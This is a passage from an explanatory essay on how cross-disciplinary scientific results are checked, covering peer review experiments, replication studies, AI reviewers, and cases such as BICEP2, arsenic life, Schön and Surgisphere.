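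Dust in our galaxy can produce the same pattern. Dust and the ancient radiation differ in how their brightness changes with frequency, so a telescope observing at several frequencies can separate them. BICEP2 observed at only one, so the team had to estimate the dust from other work, including a preliminary map it took from a slide in a talk by scientists from Planck, a European space telescope.

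Outsiders soon questioned that estimate. The physicist Raphael Flauger argued that the team had misread the slide. Its map also included unpolarised light from distant galaxies, which made the dust look less polarised than it was. In September 2014 Planck's own measurements showed that dust could account for a signal as large as BICEP2's. The two teams then combined their data, and in early 2015 they reported no significant evidence of gravitational waves. They concluded with 95 per cent confidence that *r* was below 0.12.

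Unlike OPERA, BICEP2 had measured its signal correctly, and a newer telescope at the same site saw the same pattern. The mistake was in inferring that gravitational waves had made the pattern, so repeating the experiment could not have exposed it. Checking this cross-domain inference required understanding both the early universe and what the dust map contained. Independent reanalysis raised doubts, and data at other frequencies settled the matter.

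### How specialists talk across fields

Specialists can work together without fully understanding one another. In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison compares physics to a *trading zone*, a place where people from different cultures trade. The traders may disagree about what the goods mean but still agree on an exchange, and they often develop a simplified shared language. During the Second World War, for example, the physicist Julian Schwinger worked on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He learned to express his calculations about electromagnetic fields as simple electrical circuits, which engineers could use without following the underlying theory.

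A trading zone speeds up collaboration, but its simplified exchanges can leave out conditions that matter. The BICEP2 team got a useful map from Planck's slide without an adequate explanation of what the map contained. Someone who understood both experiments might have noticed the problem.

Such a person may not need to be able to do both jobs. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work of a field, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk about it as its members do, which comes from spending a long time with them. Collins had studied gravitational-wave physicists since the 1970s without doing any of their physics, and he and his colleagues tested how well he had learned their language.

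In the test, published in 2006, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions. One asked whether a laser detector could measure a wave that made a ring of particles grow and shrink while staying circular. Collins and a real physicist wrote answers, and nine other physicists in the field tried to tell which answers were the real physicist's. Seven could not decide, and the other two picked Collins's.

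The same researchers had judges question colour-blind people who pretended to see colours normally, and people without perfect pitch who pretended to have it. The judges had trouble spotting the colour-blind people but usually caught those without perfect pitch. This fits the theory, since colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about colour, while few people hear much talk about perfect pitch.

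The test used only nine judges and seven questions, and Collins was unusually experienced. It also measured whether he could talk like a physicist, not whether he could find a physicist's mistakes. These abilities probably overlap, because he had to reason about unfamiliar questions instead of reciting answers. But a good coordinator needs to notice when an assumption that is harmless in one field causes trouble in another, and nobody tested Collins on that.

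### Who answers for a paper with thousands of authors?

The 2015 paper in which ATLAS and CMS jointly measured the Higgs boson's mass had 5,154 authors. The article and its references filled nine pages, and the names and institutions another 24. ATLAS lists its authors alphabetically, as *Large publishing consortia produce higher citation impact research* (2019) notes, so a reader cannot tell from the list who did what. CMS members start signing papers a year after they join and continue for a year after they leave.

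The philosophers Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Rebecca Kukla argue in *Accountability and Values in Radically Collaborative Research* (2014) that in some large projects nobody can answer for the result. Researchers constantly make small choices, such as which data to discard or how much risk of a false alarm to accept. These choices involve value judgements, as in Wilholt's example of the HIV test. A small study's author can explain and defend them, but when people in many places and fields make them separately, no one may be able to reconstruct them all, and readers cannot tell which errors the project as a whole has tried hardest to avoid.

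Many journals now ask for contribution statements, which list who wrote the software, who analysed the data and so on. These help readers find who is responsible for a particular piece of work, but they help less when each piece is sound and the mistake lies in how the pieces fit together. In 1997 Drummond Rennie, an editor at the medical journal *JAMA*, and two colleagues proposed that papers also name guarantors, who would vouch for the whole. But a guarantor of an ATLAS paper would have to vouch for much that she could not check.

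Araque Espinosa and colleagues describe the ATLAS spokesperson as "ultimately responsible for the scientific quality" of the experiment's results. The spokesperson can make sure the right people reviewed a paper and dealt with the objections, and can take the consequences if the paper turns out to be wrong. OPERA's spokesperson and physics coordinator both resigned in March 2012 after a divided vote of confidence, although the main fault was a loose cable.

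Another reply is that the group itself can be responsible. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be held responsible if it faces a choice that matters, can judge its options, and controls which one it takes. A collaboration like CMS seems to qualify. It hears objections, decides whether to publish, and can correct a paper later. If an outsider questions one step, the collaboration can usually find a member who understands it, even though no member understands every step.

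This reply works best for collaborations that keep records and stay together. Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla were also concerned with looser projects in medicine and climate science, whose contributors may follow different conventions. If nobody wrote down a choice and the group has broken up, there may be no one left to ask. OPERA could trace its own mistake because it still had its detector, its old data and the people who knew how the clock worked.

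## How well does peer review work when a paper crosses fields?

When somebody questions a step in a CMS paper, the collaboration can look for an expert among its own members. A journal editor has to find experts elsewhere, and usually asks two or three. These *referees*, or peer reviewers, read the manuscript and advise the editor on whether to publish it, but they rarely repeat the analysis. In a trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, referees spent a little under two hours on each paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

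### How many errors do referees find?

Editors can measure this with *planted errors*, faults inserted secretly to see whether checkers find them. In 1998 Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ* and two colleagues added eight errors to a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers, of whom 221 responded. The median reviewer found two errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16 per cent found none. Godlee's team hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports, but neither step affected how many errors they found.

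William Baxt and colleagues ran a similar test that year at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, using an invented report of a migraine drug trial. The 203 reviewers who responded missed about two thirds of its ten major errors, and 68 per cent did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008) reports the largest of these experiments. The *BMJ* sent 607 reviewers three test papers over time, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. On average, they found between 2.58 and about 3 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

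In a trial that ASAPbio describes, the journal had also trained some of the reviewers, either in a workshop or with a self-taught package. On the next test paper, the trained reviewers found about three major errors and the untrained reviewers found about two. Six months later there was no longer a clear difference. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve the detection of errors.

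Counts like these can make referees look worse than they are. One referee in the *BMJ* experiment wrote to Times Higher Education that he had listed three fatal flaws, said the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted. That is what an editor needs, but it would have scored three out of eight. In Baxt's study, only 15 of the 203 reviewers recommended accepting the invented paper. Referees seem to be better at noticing that a paper is bad than at finding everything wrong with it, which is less reassuring when a paper is good apart from one serious mistake.

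### Do referees agree with each other?

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.5 per cent in 2014 and 50.6 per cent in 2021 (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*). The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so committees choosing at random would have rejected about three quarters of each other's choices. The real committees agreed more often than that, but luck still played a large part in whether a borderline paper was accepted.

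Elizabeth Pier and colleagues found even less agreement in 2018, when they asked 43 experienced reviewers to assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two reviewers' scores for the same application were on average no closer than scores for two different applications. But all 25 had eventually won funding, so they may have been too similar in quality to rank reliably.

Kim and colleagues compared what referees wrote rather than what they recommended. They split the published referee reports on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into individual criticisms. A second referee made only 26 per cent of the criticisms the first had made, and commented on the same part of the paper in 44 per cent of cases.

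Low agreement between referees is a problem if an editor wants a verdict, but it can help her find errors. She learns more from two referees who notice different faults than from two who notice the same ones, as long as most of their criticisms are correct. The experts in Kim's study judged 92 per cent of the criticisms by each paper's best-rated human referee to be correct, and 79 per cent of those by the lowest-rated one. Much of the disagreement therefore came from referees noticing different real problems.

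### Deferring to the nearest expert

Sociologists have studied how people from different fields judge research together, mostly on panels that award grants. For *How Professors Think* (2009), Michèle Lamont interviewed members of American panels in the humanities and social sciences. The panellists followed an unwritten rule to defer to whoever was closest to a proposal's subject. An economist, for example, was not supposed to challenge a historian's judgement of a history proposal.

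This rule helps because the nearest expert knows the field's earlier work and accepted methods. An economist might otherwise mark down a historian for not working like an economist. Nearby experts also seem to be stricter. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) had 142 researchers each score 15 medical proposals, and found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own area, possibly because they could see more of the weaknesses.

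But when everyone defers to the nearest expert, a panel of ten provides little more than one opinion. That expert may also be a rival or friend of the applicant, or share a blind spot with the whole field. Katri Huutoniemi's study of panels at the Academy of Finland (2012) suggests that overlap in members' knowledge matters. Panellists who knew something about one another's subjects could argue about a judgement, while those who didn't mostly had to accept it.

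Grit Laudel (2006) examined a procedure that gives referees more chance to learn from one another. When German researchers from several disciplines apply together to set up a collaborative research centre, a group of referees visits them to ask questions and discuss the proposal. A referee who does not understand why a chemist needs a certain measurement can ask the chemist and hear how another referee reacts to the answer. These visits are expensive, and a journal could not arrange them for every manuscript.

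Interdisciplinary proposals may also do worse overall. Lindell Bromham and colleagues (2016) analysed 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council and found that the more distant a proposal's fields were from each other, the lower its chance of funding. This could mean that panels treat such work unfairly or that it is harder to do well, but we can't tell which from the funding figures alone.

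### How a step between fields goes unread

Suppose a paper combines three fields and the editor finds one referee from each. Suppose also that the referees work independently and that each notices a quarter of the errors she is equipped to notice, roughly the rate in the 1998 *BMJ* experiment.

- If any of the three could notice a particular error, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58 per cent.
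- If only one of them has the training to notice it, the chance is 25 per cent.
- If noticing it takes knowledge of two fields and no referee has both, the chance is close to zero unless the referees talk to each other.

A fourth referee from one of the same fields would raise the first two figures but would not help check a cross-domain step. The editor may not realise that anything is missing, because three favourable reports look like three endorsements of the whole paper.

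Referees do not always say which parts they understood, either. An editor who reads "the methods are sound" may not know whether the referee checked the chemistry or assumed someone else was checking it.

### The bacterium that was supposed to live on arsenic

In December 2010 the journal *Science* published a paper online about GFAJ-1, a bacterium from Mono Lake in California. Felisa Wolfe-Simon and eleven co-authors had grown it with a lot of arsenic and, they believed, almost no phosphorus. All known life uses phosphorus in the backbone of its DNA. The team concluded that GFAJ-1 could use arsenic instead, and NASA announced the finding at a press conference.

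*USA Today* later obtained the three referees' reports through a freedom of information request. Sandwalk's *Reviewing the "Arseniclife" Paper* (2013) reproduces their opening passages, which are full of praise. One referee called the methods straightforward and raised only minor points about presentation. Another admired the "many lines of evidence". The third wrote that reviewing the paper was "a rare pleasure" and thought it almost ready to publish.

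*Science* had handled the manuscript in its planetary science track. Benner, Bains and Seager (2013), in *Models and Standards of Proof in Cross-Disciplinary Science*, explain why different specialists could look at the same data and reach opposite conclusions. (Steven Benner is a chemist who had voiced his doubts at the press conference.)

Arsenic sits directly below phosphorus in the periodic table, and geologists know that the two often replace each other in minerals. For example, a continuous range of minerals lies between xenotime, a phosphate, and chernovite, an arsenate. To a geologist, the same swap in a bacterium from an arsenic-rich lake was not very surprising. A physicist might start by assuming that the bacterium was as likely to have made the swap as not, and ask which possibility the data favoured.

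Chemists, by contrast, saw the team's own data as evidence that the DNA did not contain arsenic links. If arsenic replaced phosphorus in DNA, the links in the backbone would be arsenate esters, and every known arsenate ester falls apart quickly in water. The team had separated the DNA in water and run it through a gel containing water, and it had stayed in one piece.

Different starting odds alone can produce a large disagreement. Suppose some evidence is 100 times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. A physicist who began with even odds would now put the odds at 100 to 1 in favour. A chemist who began at a million to one against would still be at 10,000 to 1 against. In this case the chemists doubted the claim even more, because they also noticed evidence against it that the others had overlooked.

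Biologists also had objections, noting that GFAJ-1 was closely related to bacteria with ordinary DNA and looked much like them. The microbiologist Rosie Redfield criticised the paper within days on her blog, RRResearch. In *Preliminary Response to Questions Concerning the Science Article* (2010), she pointed out that the team had copied the bacterium's DNA with PCR, a standard technique whose enzymes would not tolerate arsenic in place of phosphorus. When she discussed how arsenic bonds to carbon, she warned readers that she was not a chemist. The journalist Carl Zimmer asked other specialists for their views and published the replies in *Of arsenic and aliens*. The team objected that such criticism belonged in peer-reviewed journals.

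The simplest explanation was contamination. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, argues in *The ‘arsenic life’ paper’s retraction is good* (2025) that the bacteria were living on traces of phosphate in the growth medium, and that a supplementary table in the original paper showed those traces. *Science* printed the paper in 2011 with eight technical comments by critics. In 2012 two groups reported that GFAJ-1 needed phosphate and had no detectable arsenic in its DNA.

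*Science* retracted the paper on 24 July 2025. Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) reports that the editors found no fraud but that the journal now also retracts papers whose experiments do not support their main conclusions. In a blog post, the editors added that the team had not purified the DNA enough before testing it for arsenic, and they accepted responsibility for the journal's part in publishing the paper. Most of the authors objected. One of them, Ariel Anbar, says the team obtained its data correctly and answered the contamination argument in 2011, and that the dispute is about how to interpret the data.

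Even if Anbar is right about the data, the inference from the data was weak, as it was with BICEP2. The team detected arsenic alongside the DNA and concluded that it was inside the DNA. To check that inference, a referee had to know both how the instruments measured arsenic and how DNA behaves in water.

Rudy Baum, then editor of *Chemical & Engineering News*, wrote that one chemist familiar with nucleic acids would have kept the paper from being published in that form, as Yong (2010) reports in *Arsenic Bacteria 4*. The blog Astrogator's Logs argued that the referees should have covered at least four specialisms. The lack of a chemist probably explains part of the failure, but Redfield and Sanders found serious faults using biology. They also had reasons for scepticism that the referees may have lacked, since by then the claim was famous and many colleagues already doubted it. Given a clearly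 written manuscript from experienced authors, referees may assume that routine precautions, such as washing the DNA, were adequate.

### What might help?

Journals have tested several remedies, though mostly on single-field medical papers. Adding a specialist referee is one of the better-supported remedies. Erik Cobo and colleagues (2007) ran a trial at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* in which some manuscripts, chosen at random, also went to a statistical referee. Those manuscripts improved more by the time of publication, while giving referees a checklist made little difference. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* reports that editors give higher ratings to reviews by people with a background in statistics or epidemiology. Statisticians are useful for more papers than any other specialists, because almost every empirical field uses statistics to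 get from data to conclusions.

Changes to anonymity have done less to improve peer review. Van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans found that neither hiding authors' identities nor revealing reviewers' identities made an important difference to the quality of reviews or to their recommendations. Godlee still defends open review, in which reviewers sign their reports, on ethical grounds, though she concedes that the evidence is limited. Three of the five trials she considered took place at one journal. Publishing the reports could also help when a paper crosses fields, because outside readers could see that three reports discussed the microbiology and none discussed the chemistry.

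Referees can also consult one another. In 2012 the journal *eLife* began asking its referees to discuss their reports before an editor sent the authors a single letter. A chemist could then ask a microbiologist whether the DNA had been clean, so the group might catch an error that no member could find alone. But discussion can also produce agreement without improving accuracy. Pier and colleagues (2017) ran four mock NIH panels that assessed the same applications. Members of each panel agreed more after discussion, but the panels agreed less with one another. If discussion had simply brought everyone closer to the right answer, the panels should have converged too.

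It therefore seems sensible for referees to write independent reports first and then discuss the steps that nobody covered. They could also say where their expertise ends, as Redfield did on her blog. This takes almost no effort, and the editor then knows which parts need another reader. A direct test of whether discussion helps would be easy to design. A journal could plant an error that takes knowledge of two fields to spot, then compare how often referees catch it with and without discussion.

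### AI systems as referees

An AI reviewer can read a paper in minutes and has some knowledge of every field, so it might notice what a divided panel misses. Several studies have tested such systems with planted errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used papers in astrophysics and machine learning, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used papers in psychology, and *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight subject areas, from econometrics to genomics. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a reviewer built on a small language model and tests it against others.

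| Study | Papers | Planted errors | Found by the best system | Found by several systems together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in astrophysics, 15 in machine learning | 357 | 71% in astrophysics, 81% in machine learning | – |
| Litvak | 10 in psychology | 100 | 71% | 93% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | eight subject areas | four types | 72% | 83% |
| *ProReviewer* | 115 | one per paper | 27% | – |

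The best of these figures are far above the quarter to a third of errors that human referees found in the *BMJ* experiments. The comparison is loose because the papers and errors were different, and because an AI system doesn't tire or stop listing faults after finding a few fatal ones. Still, a gap this large suggests that AI reviewers are better at finding errors of this kind than a referee who has two hours for the task.

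The low result in *ProReviewer* has several likely causes. Each error changed a finding, a result or a conclusion, so a reviewer had to compare distant parts of the paper. The language models were weaker than the best ones in the other studies, and an error counted as found only if the final review listed it as a weakness. Some systems recorded an error in their working notes but left it out of the final review.

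Results also vary widely with the model and the instructions. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to ask three leading models for a referee report, the models found 60, 37 and 12 per cent of the errors in the astrophysics papers. Detailed instructions raised the lowest figure to 37 per cent. An editor told only that an AI checked a paper therefore has little idea how many of its errors the check would have found.

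Misquoted sources were the hardest errors to find. In astrophysics, Skepthical, a system the same researchers built, found 47 per cent of them, and no other system found more than 27 per cent. Skepthical had to download and read the cited papers. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, could have downloaded them but never did. In machine learning, Skepthical lost this advantage, apparently because the models' training had already covered much of that literature. A paper that crosses fields may well cite work from one field that a model's training covered thoroughly and work from another that it covered poorly, and the model's review would not necessarily show the difference.

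Litvak's systems had particular trouble noticing omissions. Every system missed the same seven of the 100 errors, and all seven were deletions. For instance, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. The inadequate purification in the arsenic paper was a similar fault, because a reader had to notice that the team hadn't taken a precaution it should have.

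None of these studies was designed to measure how well reviewers check steps that cross fields. Zubeldia and colleagues chose errors that a checker could locate at a definite point in the text, such as a changed sign in an equation or percentages that add up to more than 100. We therefore do not know whether an AI reviewer's broad knowledge helps it find errors missed by human panels whose expertise is divided among their members.

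### How often are AI reviewers wrong?

A system that objected to every sentence would find every planted error, so false alarms matter too. Litvak did not measure them, and the most successful systems in his test were generally those that made the most comments. Zubeldia and colleagues ran their reviewers on clean copies of the papers and used AI judges, cited sources and computer checks to assess the complaints. For most systems, under 10 per cent of the complaints were clearly false. But among the leading systems, 30 per cent of the complaints about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning.

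Human experts were less generous. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of the same papers. They judged 86 per cent of the criticisms by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to be correct, and 84 and 82 per cent of those by two other models. All three fell between the best-rated and lowest-rated human referees. But the AI systems' correct criticisms tended to be more important than the humans', and the scientists rated 60 per cent of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, important and well supported, compared with 48 per cent of the best-rated human's. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

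About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones no human referee made, and most of those were correct. But the AI reviewers repeated each other much more than the human referees did, so three AI reviewers add less variety than three human referees.

The scientists' most common complaint was that the AI reviewers did not know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper from CERN for not giving outsiders enough detail to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but called the criticism irrelevant because CERN collaborations normally keep such material internal. Still, GPT-5.2 had arguably identified why outsiders have to rely on the collaboration. The missing details might matter to an outsider who wants to use the result, even if a physicist in the field may not need them.

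The AI reviewers also often said that something was missing when it was in the paper or its supplementary files. An author can quickly correct this mistake by pointing to the page. A mistaken objection to the chemistry in a biology paper is harder to resolve, because an editor who could not find a chemist to review the paper may not find one to judge the objection.

In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) recommends using AI for basic checks, such as whether the citations are real and the code reproduces the reported numbers. She opposes letting it rank papers by supposed signs of quality, such as a study plan registered in advance, because authors would learn to produce those signs. The arsenic paper might have passed many of the basic checks, since its citations could all have been real and its numbers correct even though the DNA had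 not been washed enough.

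## How often do trusted results turn out wrong, and what exposes the errors?

Critics examined the arsenic paper closely because it was famous. Most papers get little attention after peer review, so counting scandals and retractions is a poor way to estimate how many results are wrong. Researchers have to retest a sample of published results instead.

The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) defines three ways to check a result. Researchers *reproduce* a result by running the same analysis on the same data. They test its *robustness* by analysing the same data in other reasonable ways, and they *replicate* it by asking the same question with new data. A failed reproduction points to a mistake in the calculation or its description. Even when a result reproduces, the data may have been a fluke, which only new data can show.

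### Checking the calculation

The Center coordinated much of SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers assessed papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 social and behavioural science journals. Data were available for only 24 per cent of a sample of 600 papers. Teams tried to reproduce 143 papers and got exactly the published result for 54 per cent of them, and at least approximately the same result for 74 per cent. Those figures were 77 and 91 per cent when the authors had shared both data and code, but 11 and 38 per cent when a team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as census records. Some of the failures probably came from vague descriptions rather than wrong results, but readers cannot tell which ones.

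For the robustness test, at least five analysts separately reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers, using whatever methods they thought best. About 74 per cent of the analyses led to the original conclusion, 24 per cent were inconclusive or found no effect, and 2 per cent found the opposite. Only 34 per cent found an effect of nearly the same size as the original. The size of a published effect therefore depends a good deal on small choices by the analyst, even when its direction does not.

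### Repeating the study

The best-known replication project, reported by the Open Science Collaboration in 2015, tried to repeat 100 studies from three psychology journals. Only 36 per cent of the replications gave a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* (Lee, 2026) lists the project's other measures of success. The replicating teams judged 39 per cent of the replications successful. In 47 per cent of cases, the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error. When the project pooled the old and new data, 68 per cent of the effects were significant in the original direction.

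*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's much larger replication attempt, which covered 274 claims from 164 papers. The teams used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed their plans in advance. The replications found a significant effect in the same direction for 49 per cent of the papers, no significant effect for 40 per cent, and a significant effect in the opposite direction for 10 per cent.

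Tyner and colleagues also applied twelve other criteria, and the success rate ranged from 29 to 75 per cent. The most generous criterion pools the original data with the new data, so the original result is partly used as evidence for itself. The strictest requires the original effect to lie within the replication's margin of error, so even a replication that finds a clearly larger effect counts as a failure.

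Laboratory results are no better. In the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, more than 50 laboratories repeated biomedical experiments by Brazilian scientists. The initiative reported in 2025 that between 15 and 45 per cent of 47 experiments had replicated, depending on the criterion. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* reports a replication rate of 28 per cent in that field.

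These rates should not be applied to science as a whole. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard et al., 2025) found that 67 per cent of large projects of this kind were in the social sciences and only 12 per cent in the physical sciences. Even in SCORE, the researchers chose papers at random but could repeat only those for which they found a willing team and enough money.

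### What does a failed replication show?

A replication can fail for several reasons, and the most common may be that the original study found a real effect but overestimated its size. The failed replications therefore don't show that about half of the original claims were false.

The typical original study in SCORE had about 206 participants and reported a correlation of 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The typical replication had 545 participants and found a correlation of 0.10. Suppose the true correlation is 0.10. Studies of 206 people will find correlations above or below that by chance, but only correlations of about 0.14 or more will be statistically significant, which happens roughly 30 per cent of the time. If journals publish mainly significant results, readers will mainly see studies that overestimated the effect.

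A repeat of one of these studies with 545 people would almost always detect a true correlation of 0.25, which is why Tyner and colleagues could say that their replications typically had a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting the original effect. If the true correlation were 0.10, however, the chance would be only about 65 per cent, so about a third of such replications would fail even though the effect exists.

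A failed replication can even support the original claim. Lee gives the example of a small follow-up study that finds an effect of the same size as the original but has too few participants to reach statistical significance. Combining several weak results can also produce stronger evidence. Individual trials of the drug tamoxifen found no significant effect on survival from breast cancer, but a combined analysis did.

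van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested the criteria themselves and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a verdict. They recommend estimating the size of the effect from both studies, with a correction for the fact that the original was chosen because it was significant. One of their methods compares four possibilities for each pair of studies, namely no effect and a small, medium or large one. In SCORE's data, the evidence clearly favoured no effect in 21 per cent of pairs and some particular effect in 56 per cent. In the other 23 per cent it was inconclusive.

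Perhaps a fifth of these published effects appear not to exist, and many of the others are real but much smaller than reported. This breakdown is more useful than "half failed", though a tiny effect may be as disappointing as none to someone deciding whether to spend money on an intervention.

A successful replication is not conclusive, since both studies may share the same measurement error. The OPERA experiment's second run repeated its false finding that neutrinos travel faster than light, because it used the same loose cable.

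People can often predict which results will fail to replicate. The Center for Open Science reports that two groups of human forecasters in SCORE, one using structured discussion and the other betting on outcomes, were right 76 and 78 per cent of the time. People therefore doubted many weak results before anyone repeated the studies, but those doubts were not in the published papers. None of the three automated methods that SCORE tried was consistently effective. Lee warns that the designers of one earlier model presented it as a predictor of "replicability" in general, although it had learned from the replicating teams' own verdicts, which counted 39 per cent of the studies as successes. It would be unreliable for predicting success by the pooled result, a criterion that 68 per cent of the studies met.

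### When nobody else has seen the data

The replication projects mostly concern honest work. When a colleague invents or misrepresents data, a collaboration's ordinary division of labour can hide it.

Around 2000, Jan Hendrik Schön, a young physicist at Bell Labs, seemed to be turning organic materials into superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors. His co-authors included Christian Kloc, who grew the crystals, and Bertram Batlogg, a distinguished senior physicist. *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) found that Schön had made nearly all the devices, taken the measurements and processed the data alone. No co-author had witnessed any of the most significant results.

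Other laboratories could not repeat Schön's work, but for a long time this did not show that his results were wrong, because the technique might have been very hard to master. Schön coated his samples with a machine at his old university in Konstanz, Germany, and nobody elsewhere could make such good coatings. Physicists could dismiss a failed attempt as clumsy, and a laboratory could prove its skill only by getting the disputed result. The sociologist Harry Collins calls this sort of deadlock the experimenter's regress.

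According to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002), managers heard of problems in autumn 2001 and blamed them on sloppiness. In spring 2002, physicists inside and outside Bell Labs noticed that figures in different papers looked almost the same, though they supposedly showed different materials. Referees would have struggled to notice this because each normally reads only one manuscript.

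The committee asked for the raw data and learned that Schön had deleted nearly all of it. He said his computer had lacked space. No working devices survived either, so the committee could not say whether any of the effects were real. But early drafts of his papers still contained the numbers behind the graphs. In one graph of a superconducting plastic, two curves represented different conditions, but one was the other multiplied by 3.96, except at a single point. Another paper reported a precision that would have required about 5,000 measurements. The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined.

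The committee cleared every co-author of misconduct and found that their laboratory practices were normal for their fields. This is worrying, because normal practice allowed two years of spectacular claims to rest on one person's work that no one else had witnessed. The committee found no accepted standard for judging whether the co-authors had been careful enough, and left the question open in one case. Physics Today indicates that the committee was concerned about Batlogg. His dependence on Schön was largely translucent, since he had the expertise to assess the measurements, and he did ask for more data. Some colleagues could not understand why he never went to Konstanz to watch.

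Kloc's position was more difficult because he sent crystals to groups around the world and could not be present at every measurement. *The Epistemological Importance of Trust in Science* (Frost-Arnold, 2008) argues that science benefits greatly when researchers trust each other enough to share materials and technical knowledge, but that it must balance trust with distrust. A reasonable balance might be to check extraordinary claims most closely when only one person has seen the evidence. Bell Labs responded by requiring scientists to archive their electronic records and post manuscripts internally for comment.

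Eighteen years later, three doctors relied on a company in much the same way. On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a paper reporting that Covid-19 patients who took hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, were more likely to die. The paper was supposedly based on the records of about 96,000 patients from hospitals on six continents. The records came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the four authors. His co-authors had not checked them against any hospital's own files. After the paper appeared, the World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug.

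Outside researchers soon questioned the number of patients and the unusually complete information about them. According to Medical Xpress (2020), the *Guardian* looked up the company's few listed employees and found that they included a science fiction author and an adult model. The newspaper also noticed that the study reported more Covid-19 deaths in Australia than the whole country had recorded by that date.

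The co-authors then asked independent reviewers to examine the full dataset. *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020) explains that Surgisphere refused to hand it over, citing agreements with its clients. The three withdrew the paper on 4 June because they could no longer vouch for the data. Surgisphere's refusal removed the only reason for believing the result, though it did not prove that the records were invented. On the same day, *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another Surgisphere paper, published on 1 May, whose authors also admitted that not all of them had had access to the raw data.

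Opinions differ on whether referees should catch such problems. After the Schön case, the journal editor Donald Levy told Physics Today that referees have to assume good faith, because a paper is almost impossible to evaluate once they suspect fraud. After Surgisphere, the psychologist Chris Chambers said in comments carried by Research Professional News' *Papers in Lancet and NEJM retracted over data access issues* that peer review should have resolved such basic concerns about the data. Levy is probably right that referees cannot investigate every author, but an editor can send one email asking who besides the supplier has seen the raw data.

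In the third case, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was the sole author, so there were no co-authors to ask. He posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* in late 2024. The paper reported that a large American company had given an AI tool to more than 1,000 scientists, who then discovered 44 per cent more new materials. Two eminent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, publicly praised the work. They could judge the statistical design, but the paper didn't name the company, and evidently nobody had confirmed with the company that the experiment took place.

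The two economists had the expertise to judge the paper's economics but were badly placed to notice that its materials science was implausible. In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked them how the tool worked, and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have achieved such gains. They could not resolve his doubts and took the matter to MIT. In May the university announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data and asked for the paper to be removed from the internet. It cited student privacy and gave no details, so the public still does not know exactly what was wrong.

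### What exposes errors, and how quickly?

| Result | What exposed the problem | Time from announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Surgisphere's paper in *The Lancet* | Implausible numbers, then a refused request for raw data | 13 days |
| OPERA's fast neutrinos | Inspection of the equipment | About 5 months |
| MIT paper on AI and materials | Questions from someone who knew the other field | About 6 months |
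| Schön's superconducting plastic | Duplicated figures, then numbers left in old drafts | About 18 months |
| Arsenic in bacterial DNA | New measurements by two other groups | About 19 months |
| Walter's step in the classification | Translation into Lean | About 40 years |

Only the arsenic claim was rejected mainly because somebody repeated the work. In the other cases, people examined how the result was produced or compared it with something they already knew. Such checks can be much faster than repeating the work. Comparing a paper's death toll with a national total takes minutes, whereas physicists spent months trying to make Schön's devices.

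How long an error took to find depended heavily on how many people cared about the result. Surgisphere's *Lancet* paper affected patients in a pandemic, and thousands of doctors read it at once. The company's earlier paper had the same weakness but attracted less suspicion until the *Lancet* paper appeared. The table makes science look faster at finding errors than it is, because it includes only errors that somebody eventually found.

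### Does science correct itself?

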